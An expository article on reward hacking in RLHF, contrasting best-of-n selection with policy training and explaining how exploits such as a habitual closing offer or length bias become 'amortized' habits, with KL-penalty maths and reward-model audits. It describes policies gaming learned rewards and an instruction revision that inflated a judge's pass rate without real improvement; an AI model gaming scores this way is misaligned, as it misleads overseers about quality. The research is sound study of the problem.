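# Amortized reward exploits in reinforcement learning from human feedback

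## Two ways to optimize against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions passably well, usually because they have fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats this sequence as the standard pipeline. Researchers call the language model a policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The starting model is the base policy.

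A developer can also use the score without training the language model, by drawing several responses to a prompt and showing the user the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-n sampling. Both this method and reinforcement learning favor high-scoring responses, so both can favor bad ones where the score is wrong. But best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, so its effects don't carry over to later responses as those of reinforcement learning do.

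Developers still train models against learned scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes a reinforcement learning stage on 75,815 prompts in which an openly available reward model supplies every score. The recipe also subtracts a penalty that grows with response length.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so RLHF collects comparisons. The reward model that learns from them is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer removed and a new part added that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training ties this number to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model:

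P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of one point between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response would not change these probabilities, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

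A comparison records which response the user preferred, but not why. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public preference dataset, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that this was true as of the model's last update, and advises the user to check a current source. The user preferred the second, which is more accurate but also longer, more hedged and more solicitous, and any of these differences could explain the label equally well. Many thousands of labels remove some of the ambiguity, but where accuracy and length tend to be correlated in the data, the reward model can rely on length and still predict most labels correctly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n more robust, lists response length, formatting and style as the usual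 spurious cues.

In the simplest version of the model, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, with the same weights for every prompt. If training on the comparisons gives some surface feature a positive weight, that feature raises the score of any answer that has it, whether the answer is about tax law or butter. Other errors come from an odd combination of features that occurs in one response to one prompt and perhaps nowhere else.

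The score is therefore a proxy for what the developers want, and is usually called the proxy reward. A reward model can predict annotators' choices well on average and still be a poor thing to maximize. Average accuracy describes the responses in the comparison data, but optimization favors responses with unusually high scores, some of which are high because the reward model is wrong. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this problem, called overoptimization, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but higher scores no longer reliably indicate responses closer to what the developers want.

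An error in the proxy can do harm only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks all responses correctly, so selecting on it is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. This result concerns what some policy could do; finding out how much damage a particular optimizer does with a particular reward model requires measuring the true reward.

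Measuring the true reward with human raters is expensive. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a method that many later experiments copy. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels instead of human ones. They could then optimize against a small model and measure the gold reward at every stage at almost no cost. However, the gold model is also a learned model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may correlate with one another, and that their setting leaves out the gap between what a labeller picks and what people want. If the gold model and the smaller model both give long answers higher scores, long answers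 will count as real improvement. This matters when comparing studies, because "gold reward" means human judgement in some and a larger reward model in others.

### Best-of-n on one prompt

Suppose a user asks in what year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. The answer is 1830. Suppose also that the reward model has two faults. It gives half a point extra to any response, on any subject, that closes with an offer of further help. And through some accident of its training it gives a high score to the date 1829 in answer to this one question. The base policy produces four responses (the scores are invented):

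| Response | Proxy reward | A careful human judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1830, stated plainly | 1.0 | correct |
| 1830, then an offer of further help | 1.5 | correct, no better than the plain answer |
| 1830, with a muddled digression | 0.7 | correct, slightly worse |
| 1829, stated plainly | 1.8 | wrong |

Best-of-4 returns the response with the false date. If none of the four samples had contained that date, it would have returned the response with the closing offer. It discards the other three responses and does not change the language model's parameters.

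The next user asks how to soften butter quickly. The date 1829 is irrelevant to this question, but a closing offer would again add half a point to the score. Best-of-n can only return a response that the base policy has produced, so it gains the half point only if one of the new draws contains the offer. That depends on the number of draws and on the base rate, which is the probability that a single response from the base policy has the feature. As Wahi puts it, selection can expose rarer errors in the scorer as n grows, but it has to sample them first. The search on the railway question does not shorten the search on the butter question.

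### One policy-gradient step on a batch of prompts

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was for years the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. A step begins with a batch of, say, two hundred prompts, including the railway question. The current policy writes one response to each, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the policy's expected score on each prompt. Subtracting that estimate from the actual score gives the advantage, which is positive if the response scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse.

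The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction

average over the batch of: advantage(x, y) × ∇θ log πθ(y | x).

The second factor is the change in the parameters that would make response y more probable after prompt x. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, each in proportion. PPO also cuts off the incentive to change any probability by more than a small factor in a single update, so the policy moves gradually. (Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the value function and compares each response with others drawn for the same prompt. The rest of the argument is the same.)

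All two hundred prompts in that expression share the same θ. Suppose twenty of the responses, on unrelated subjects, happen to end with an offer of further help and, all else equal, each scored about half a point above expectation because of it. Their contributions to the average differ in most respects, since a recipe and a tax question have little in common, but they all push θ toward making a closing offer more probable. If the policy happened to write the false date, that response contributes too, but it is one of two hundred and pushes only toward changing how the model answers a question about one railway.

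After the step, the policy is slightly more likely to end a response with an offer. The next batch therefore contains a few more offers for the next update to reinforce. This can continue until nearly every response ends with one. By then the value function's predictions include the bonus, so the reinforcement fades, but the behavior persists because a response without an offer now scores below the prediction.

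How widely the habit generalizes is an empirical question. A policy that makes its offers only on the kinds of prompt it trained on would satisfy the formula equally well. A neural network that shares nearly all its parameters across subjects will probably learn a broader habit, but the mechanism alone doesn't guarantee this. Training can make behaviour routine that no one would otherwise see in a practical number of samples. Calling this behaviour new is a little misleading, because a standard language model, as Wahi notes, assigns some positive probability to every finite string of text.

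To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the base policy. For each response the current policy produces, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the base policy shows how much more likely it has become. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over many responses, measured in nats. It is zero if the policies are identical, and one nat if every response the current policy produces is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the base policy. The measure also applies to best-of-n, because selection changes which responses come out even though it doesn't change the parameters. In that case, the divergence can be computed from n.

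Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to measure how much optimization a policy has undergone when comparing different methods. A policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, for instance by switching from British to American spelling, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. For the same reason, a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but doesn't distinguish a change that improves the answer from one that adds a closing offer.

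### What "amortized" means here

From here on, an exploit is a feature of responses that raises the proxy reward without a matching rise in the gold reward. The closing offer and the false date are both exploits. If people valued closing offers at half a point, the reward model would have scored the offer correctly, and the offer would not be an exploit. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put exploits of surface features such as verbosity, politeness and formatting in a separate class, which they consider the most common. They attribute this to such features being easier to produce than better reasoning.

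The false date is a prompt-specific exploit because it raises the learned reward on only one prompt. The closing offer raises it on almost every prompt, and becomes an amortized exploit once training has stored it in the policy's parameters, so that it appears on new prompts without any search.

The word "amortize" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over the period in which it brings a benefit. In machine learning, *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses it for methods that learn to predict the solutions of optimization problems instead of solving each one from scratch. These methods exploit structure that similar problems share, and they can be orders of magnitude faster. Their reliance on shared structure explains why the two exploits fare so differently. Scoring well on the railway question and on the butter question are separate problems, but the closing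 offer is part of a good solution to both.

Beren's post on the LessWrong forum, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization, which computes a fresh answer to each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. A reader's comment under the post applies the distinction to language models. Rejection sampling with a reward model, which in this setting amounts to best-of-n, requires many generations for every prompt, while RLHF does the extra computation during training and afterwards needs one generation per prompt. RLHF doesn't fully fit Beren's definition of amortized optimization, in which the learner imitates a collection of finished solutions, because policy-gradient methods don't train on such a collection. The commenter suggests that fine-tuning the model on the winners of rejection sampling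 would be a closer match. This hybrid selects high-reward responses and then trains the model to produce them, so a closing offer that is repeatedly selected could become a habit this way too.

Two borderline cases clarify the definition. If best-of-n happens to return a closing offer on every prompt for a day, a user can't tell the result from a habit, but the exploit is not amortized, and it falls back to its base rate as soon as someone turns selection off. A policy that sees the railway question repeatedly in training may memorize the answer 1829. That error is stored in the parameters, but it remains prompt-specific because it doesn't carry over to other prompts.

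A trick can persist in a model's written instructions as well as in its parameters. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic procedure revised these instructions. One revision raised the pass rate on a judge's measure of reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Because the trick was in the instructions, it applied to every later input without any change to the model's weights, though people could at least read the instructions, unlike the parameters.

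This affects how researchers test reward models. Best-of-n is convenient because it needs no training run and has few settings to get wrong. If a team tries it on a new reward model and finds little damage, the reward model may be sound, or its worst fault may lie in a feature that the base policy seldom produces. A few dozen samples per prompt would rarely include that feature, but thousands of training steps could make it universal. If the team finds a lot of damage, it might consist of false dates that differ from prompt to prompt, which would give a trained policy little to carry over to other prompts. The commenter under Beren's post wanted a closely related experiment on how the trained policy's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts relates to the reward model's, and how both compare with rejection sampling. If selection has to find each exploit afresh while training keeps the ones it finds,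 it is unclear how much a best-of-n experiment can show about training.

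## What the mathematics says about searching and learning

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that its output probabilities have an exact formula, which limits what we can learn about a reward model by searching over a few samples. The ideal solution to the reinforcement learning objective has a similar formula. That solution is also separate for each prompt, so the objective alone can't explain why a trained policy would carry an exploit from one prompt to another.

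### The limits of selection

Fix a prompt x and a response y. Let F be the probability that a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if no draw beats it and at least one draw is y itself. If no two responses tie, this has probability

F^n − (F⁻)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive this expression in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar obtain the same one in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) while studying how to build preference datasets.

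The difference F − F⁻ is the base probability of y. The best-of-n probability, F^n − (F⁻)^n, equals that difference multiplied by a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so best-of-n can raise the probability of a response by at most a factor of n. Best-of-16 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most 16 in a million, however high its score. The bound also holds for any group of responses, such as all those that end by offering more help, because the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

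Best-of-n is most likely to find an exploit when every response that contains it outscores every response that doesn't. It then returns the exploit whenever at least one draw contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the exploit's base rate.

| Base rate p | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | Draws needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63% | about 690 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | about 1% | about 69,000 |

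These percentages are upper bounds, because a response with a half-point bonus can still lose to one without the bonus that is better by more than half a point. A team that runs best-of-16 on 500 test prompts draws 8,000 responses. These should include about eight instances of a one-in-1,000 exploit, which are easy to miss in an average over 500 outputs. The chance that they include a one-in-100,000 exploit is only about 8%.

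The factor-n bound also limits the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy to log n. The figure that researchers usually quote is somewhat lower:

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy can be derived by ranking responses by score. A response's rank u is the share of the base policy's probability that lies at or below it. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of a response at that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n draws. Since log u averages −1/n over those draws, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.83 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

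The derivation is exact only if the scores are continuous, so that no single response has positive probability. Language models produce discrete strings, and for these Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier papers had stated. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers, δ is tiny and the error hardly matters. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The error can be much larger for short answers. In an example with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A base policy that answers the railway question with the same sentence half the time would be a similar case.

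### The regularized optimum

In reinforcement learning the usual aim is to maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the base policy, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses to x. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The form is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

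*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. On any one prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and π*. The policy does not affect Z(x), so the objective is highest when the policy matches π* and the divergence is zero. The full objective averages these single-prompt objectives, and a policy that can behave differently on every prompt can maximize each of them separately. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent from the start.

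If the half-point closing offer is unrelated to the rest of the response's score, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an offer by exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.1 the multiplier is 148, which raises an offer with a base rate of 0.001 to about 13% of responses. With β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the offer appears in 96% of responses. At the same β, an exploit with the same bonus and a base rate of 0.00001 would reach 18%. In best-of-n, n limits the increase, but there is no such limit here.

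A policy at this optimum could end nearly every response with an offer, which would look like a habit. It would do so because the reward model gives the offer the same bonus on every prompt, and the result would be the same if each prompt had its own language model. The formula treats the false date on the railway question the same way. The optimal policy for a prompt about tax law doesn't depend on anything learned from a prompt about butter.

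One can approximate the optimum without any training. Sampling from it directly is impractical because the normalizing sum runs over every possible continuation of the text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a number *n* from a Poisson distribution, generating *n* + 1 responses, and returning the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this method reaches the same average proxy reward as the optimum with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as an inference-time approximation to RLHF.

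That description fits the solution of the objective better than a policy at the end of a training run. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. A run also covers a limited set of prompts, with a handful of responses to each. The policy's behavior on all other prompts depends on how its training generalizes.

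### One logit or many

A model with a single decision isolates the effect of shared weights. After writing its answer, the policy either adds an exploit or doesn't. The log-odds of adding it, called the logit, start at −11.5, which corresponds to a base rate of 0.00001. The exploit is worth half a point on every prompt. A training run draws 16 responses to each of 250,000 prompts, 4 million samples in all. Before any reinforcement it would meet the exploit at the base rate, which makes about 40 times over the whole run. (These numbers, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.)

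Best-of-16 on the same prompts also draws 4 million samples and samples the exploit about 40 times. It returns the exploit on at most about 40 prompts and does not change the base rate.

If the policy instead has a separate logit for each prompt, each encounter with the exploit raises only that prompt's logit, here by 0.5. The policy encounters the exploit once on each of about 40 of the 250,000 prompts. The exploit's probability rises from 0.00001 to about 0.000016 on those prompts and stays at the base rate on all others, including new ones.

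If all prompts share one logit, the first encounter with the exploit raises its odds by a factor of 1.65 on every prompt, so the second comes sooner, and the third sooner still. After 23 encounters, the policy is about as likely to use the exploit as not. Reaching that point takes about 250,000 samples on average, a sixteenth of the run, because the waits shrink so quickly. The exploit then appears at the same rate on prompts that were not in the run.

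How soon an exploit spreads depends on the size of each update. If each sample of the exploit raises its logit by a small amount d, the exploit starts to spread rapidly after roughly 1/(p·d) samples, where p is its initial probability. With p = 0.00001, this happens within a run of 4 million samples only if d is larger than about 1/40. With d = 0.01, the exploit would still appear in fewer than two responses per 100,000 at the end of the run. Sharing makes it possible for a rare exploit to spread, but a run that is short or uses small updates can end before it does.

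Pooling also averages out noise. Suppose the rest of a response's score varies with a standard deviation of one point. A response with the half-point bonus will still score below expectation about 31% of the time, and the update will then make the exploit less likely. Pooling 40 such responses reduces the chance of an update in the wrong direction to below one in 1,000.

If the bonus varies between prompts, the shared logit moves according to the average bonus. If an offer earns half a point on 80% of prompts and nothing on the rest, its logit still rises steadily. The answer 1829 earns a bonus on one question but loses points on every other date question where the policy samples it, so its average can easily be negative.

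### Sharing in a small transformer

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this contrast on a network small enough that they could calculate every response probability. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. In place of a reward model, they used a pass/fail verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong string on each problem. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's total number of errors fixed.

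The probability that an accepted answer was wrong, averaged over problems, was 12.8% in the base policy. The regularized optimum leaves this probability unchanged, because every accepted answer earns the same reward and so has its probability multiplied by the same factor. After training with shared weights, it was 2.5% when each problem accepted its own wrong string, and averaged 16.0% when all 64 problems accepted the same one. When each problem had its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same parameters, the probability was no longer related to the number of problems that accepted the same wrong string.

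The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ended between 2% and 56%, with a median below the base policy's figure. Other training setups gave clearer results. With plain gradient descent, the wrong share rose from 5.1% to 100% as the number of problems that accepted the same string increased. With GRPO, it rose from about 10 percentage points below the base policy's figure to 66 points above it. Sharing an error across more problems led to more exploitation at every learning rate at which training converged. The learning rate affected whether a given string became more or less common than it was at the start. At the two highest rates with the default optimizer, even strings that only one problem accepted became more common.

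Errors that are accepted on only one problem are suppressed more than the contrast between shared and separate logits would suggest. Training lowers a string's probability on problems where it is rejected, and with shared weights this also lowers its probability on the problem where it is accepted. Li and colleagues derive an approximate condition for a string to become more common. The fraction of the policy's probability on the string that falls on problems where it is accepted, weighted by how strongly the problems affect one another, must exceed the policy's current pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so an error can spread early and recede later. They caution that the condition covers only one of several effects of comparable size.

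The starting policy therefore matters as well. When Li and colleagues prepared a base policy that produced the same wrong string about equally often on every problem, training suppressed the string unless the verifier accepted it on all 64 problems. Most surface features would face a less strict requirement under a learned reward model. A verifier withholds the entire reward when it rejects an answer, while a reward model that doesn't favor closing offers on some prompts just gives no bonus there.

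In their last experiment, they made the verifier accept one wrong string shared by all problems and another specific to each problem, then compared removing the shared string with removing the specific ones. Each repair removed 64 verifier errors, so the two were equal by error count. Removing the shared string left the trained policy with 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for removing the specific ones, and the gap grew to 38 points when the learning rate was tripled. The network is tiny, though, and it learned the wrong strings from contaminated demonstrations instead of discovering them during reinforcement learning. Two-digit answers also leave no room for a style such as hedging, which can be worded in many ways.

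### Splitting the reward model's error

A simple statistical model separates errors like the closing offer from errors like the false date. Suppose a response's proxy score is the sum of its true quality, a shared error that depends on a feature common to many prompts, and an idiosyncratic error specific to that response. Assume the three are independent and normally distributed across the base policy's responses to a prompt, with variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which are made up and chosen to add to 1.

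The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. Each component contributes to the highest-scoring response's score in proportion to its variance, so about 0.88 of the best-of-16 gain comes from quality, 0.18 from shared error and 0.71 from idiosyncratic error. Half of the apparent improvement is therefore real, and four-fifths of the rest is idiosyncratic error.

A trained policy answers a new prompt without consulting the reward model, so it can't select the responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model's idiosyncratic errors on the policy's responses should therefore average close to zero, unless the policy has memorized answers from nearly identical training prompts. The shared error remains, because the feature that raised scores in training also raises them on the new prompt. Improvements in quality also divide into those that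 carry over to new prompts, such as learning to check arithmetic, and those that don't, such as learning when a particular railway opened.

Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 variance in quality comes from features that carry over to new prompts. A policy that uses only these features and the shared error then has a total variance of 0.3 available. For normal variables with total variance V, a divergence of K nats allows an increase of at most √(2KV). With the same 1.83 nats as best-of-16, the best such policy gains about 1.05 points.

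| | Quality | Shared error | Idiosyncratic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Trained policy on new prompts | 0.70 | 0.35 | about 0 |

In this example, a best-of-16 test overstates the total error that training would exploit but understates the lasting habit by half. If the divergence were four times as large, both of the trained policy's gains would double, and its shared error would reach 0.70.

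Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. With normal errors, half of the score gained through best-of-n comes from real quality at every n, so true quality never falls. This conflicts with the curves Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments, in which gold reward eventually declines. A small change to the model produces a decline. If one response in 1,000 receives an undeserved 10 extra points, the average gain in quality is about 0.87 at n = 16 and 1.14 at n = 100, but only 0.68 at n = 1,000, because most of the winners at that point have the extra points. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that as n grows the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

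Measured rewards aren't normally distributed either. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines a large reward model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, which suggests that good responses may run out sooner than the normal model predicts.

The components may not be independent. If longer answers in the base policy's samples tend to be better, selecting for length will improve quality for a while, even if length has no value in itself. Shared and idiosyncratic errors are also less sharply divided than in the mathematical model. If a reward model overrates precise dates, for example, the error affects many history questions but not cooking questions.

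Variance is a particularly poor measure of how much a rare exploit can raise the score. A half-point bonus with a base rate of 0.001 contributes about 0.00025 to the variance of the score, or one part in 4,000, so it would look negligible in an analysis of base-policy samples. A policy that learned to use it on every prompt would still gain the full half point. The gain from such a feature is also capped, because a response either ends with an offer or doesn't, whereas length can keep growing for as long as the reward model scores longer responses higher.

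### The KL cost of a habit

If a base policy uses an exploit in a fraction p of its responses, any policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence from the base policy of at least log(1/p). A policy reaches this minimum by keeping the base policy's relative probabilities among the responses that use the exploit, which makes each of them 1/p times as probable as before. The minimum is about 6.9 nats for p = 0.001 and 11.5 nats for p = 0.00001.

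The penalty averages the KL divergence over all prompts. If a policy always uses a trick that the reference model uses once in 1,000 responses, the average is 6.9 nats whether there are a hundred prompts or a million, even though a person could describe the whole change in one sentence. A policy that used a different one-in-1,000 trick on each prompt would have the same average, so KL divergence can't distinguish an amortized exploit from a large collection of prompt-specific ones.

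Whether using an exploit in every response raises the reward by more than the penalty depends on how often the base policy already uses it. At β = 0.05, the penalty for always using the one-in-1,000 exploit is about 0.35 points, less than the half point it adds to the reward. For the one-in-100,000 exploit, the penalty is 0.58 points, which is more than it adds. But if the base policy already ends a quarter of its responses with an offer, ending all of them that way produces a divergence of 1.4 nats, and the penalty is only 0.07 points. A penalty strong enough to stop this would also block most useful changes. Li and colleagues saw a similar drawback in their multiplication task. When each problem had its own wrong string, training without a penalty reduced the wrong answers. Raising β to 0.3 brought them back to the base policy's level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

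The KL penalty can also fail to prevent exploits when reward errors are very large. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives a score of 10,000 to a response that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time adds 100 points to its average score, while its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also offers an explanation of why policies with high proxy reward and low real reward can appear at only moderate divergence.

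Developers can instead penalize chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio minus one, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. If the trained policy always uses an exploit with base rate p, the chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, which is 999 for a base rate of 0.001 and 99,999 for 0.00001. In tests across five environments, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that it often prevented reward hacking better than KL divergence did. It penalizes rare behavior much more heavily, but the offer that the base policy makes a quarter of the time would still incur a small penalty, with a value of 3.

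### A scaling law without a trained policy

Aouad and colleagues showed in September 2026 that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Their theoretical model starts with a large universe of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of these responses admissible, each with probability p. This p measures how much the sets of suitable answers overlap between prompts, and so how far comparisons made for one prompt can help with another. It is not the base rate of an exploit. For any policy within the budget, Aouad and colleagues prove that

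gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

One half of the bound concerns divergence. Raising the average of a normal variable by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.83 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92 standard deviations. Selecting on a perfect score raises the average by 1.77, so best-of-n wastes little divergence.

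The other half concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best available choice is the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this bound by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair in a small set of responses. They conclude that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

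In the mathematical model, rewards are independent from one response to the next, so no feature, such as a closing offer, can raise the scores of many responses at once. In the constructed case, the proxy is the average true reward given the data, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. This equality does not hold for a reward model that consistently gives extra reward for length.

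Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its judgements. The best gold reward reached by best-of-n followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for a curve in the square root of M. Their test couldn't distinguish the predicted curve from the log M curve in this case, but it could for both larger proxies. They increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

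They then repeated the analysis with tilting, which they present as an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and found the same pattern. But neither method involved training a policy. The base policy had produced a fixed pool of 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. Best-of-n selected from this pool, and tilting reweighted the responses in it using the formula for the regularized optimum. An exploit with a base rate of 0.00001 would appear in the pools of only about ten prompts, and no reweighting could produce it for the rest. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

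## Which features reward models favour on most prompts

The closing offer that earned half a point on every prompt was a made-up example. Researchers don't need to train a policy to find out whether real reward models give such bonuses, because they can score any text with a reward model. Auditing reward models this way shows which exploits would raise the score on many prompts, and so which ones would be useful for a policy to store.

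### Changing one feature at a time

An audit that correlates scores with a feature such as length can mislead, because longer answers often contain more information and the reward model may be rewarding that instead. To isolate the feature, auditors ask a language model to rewrite a response and change only that feature. But the rewriter may also fix a clumsy sentence or leave traces of its own style, which can affect the score. RATE (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators) reduces this problem by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The auditor compares the two rewrites with each other because both carry the rewriter's traces.

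In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to test length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, with 100 queries for each. For the first three, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. For flattery, they generated queries that state an opinion the response can agree with. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote as the human preference. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

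The reward models gave the higher score to the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, to the vaguer version in about 61%, to the longer one in 60.1% and to the one with more jargon in 47.5%. People preferred the structured version about as often, and they disagreed with the reward models on only 12.6% of those pairs. So list structure, the feature with the strongest effect on the score, was hardly an exploit on these questions. Length is more likely to be one, since people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs.

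People chose jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. The reward models clearly overrated it but still scored it lower in slightly more than half of pairs, so training on their scores might not consistently push a model toward jargon. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs, so their errors look scattered and not like a fixed bonus for flattery. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose flattery in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.

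In 2,500 examples from the preference data behind all four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that when only one response in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances like this one, but some of the apparent amplification comes from the measure, which counts only how often the list version scores higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly that bonus would score the list version higher in every pair where nothing else differed. The measure ignores the average margin, which is what training responds to.

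The human judgments about length are weak evidence. The reported agreement figures imply that all three judges picked the same version in only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a majority, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness, where the researchers did the judging themselves. The rewrites also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In a printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled categories while the specific one is prose, so part of the vague answer's higher score may be a reward for structure.

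### Newer reward models

Some of these preferences have since changed direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It tested the effect of length on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one, averaging about 170 and 180 words respectively, and then padded the correct answer to about 480. If padding had no effect, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one as often after padding as before.

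The oldest of the five did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models made the opposite error and scored short wrong answers above padded correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. A policy trained against one of these models might therefore become too terse, at least on maths.

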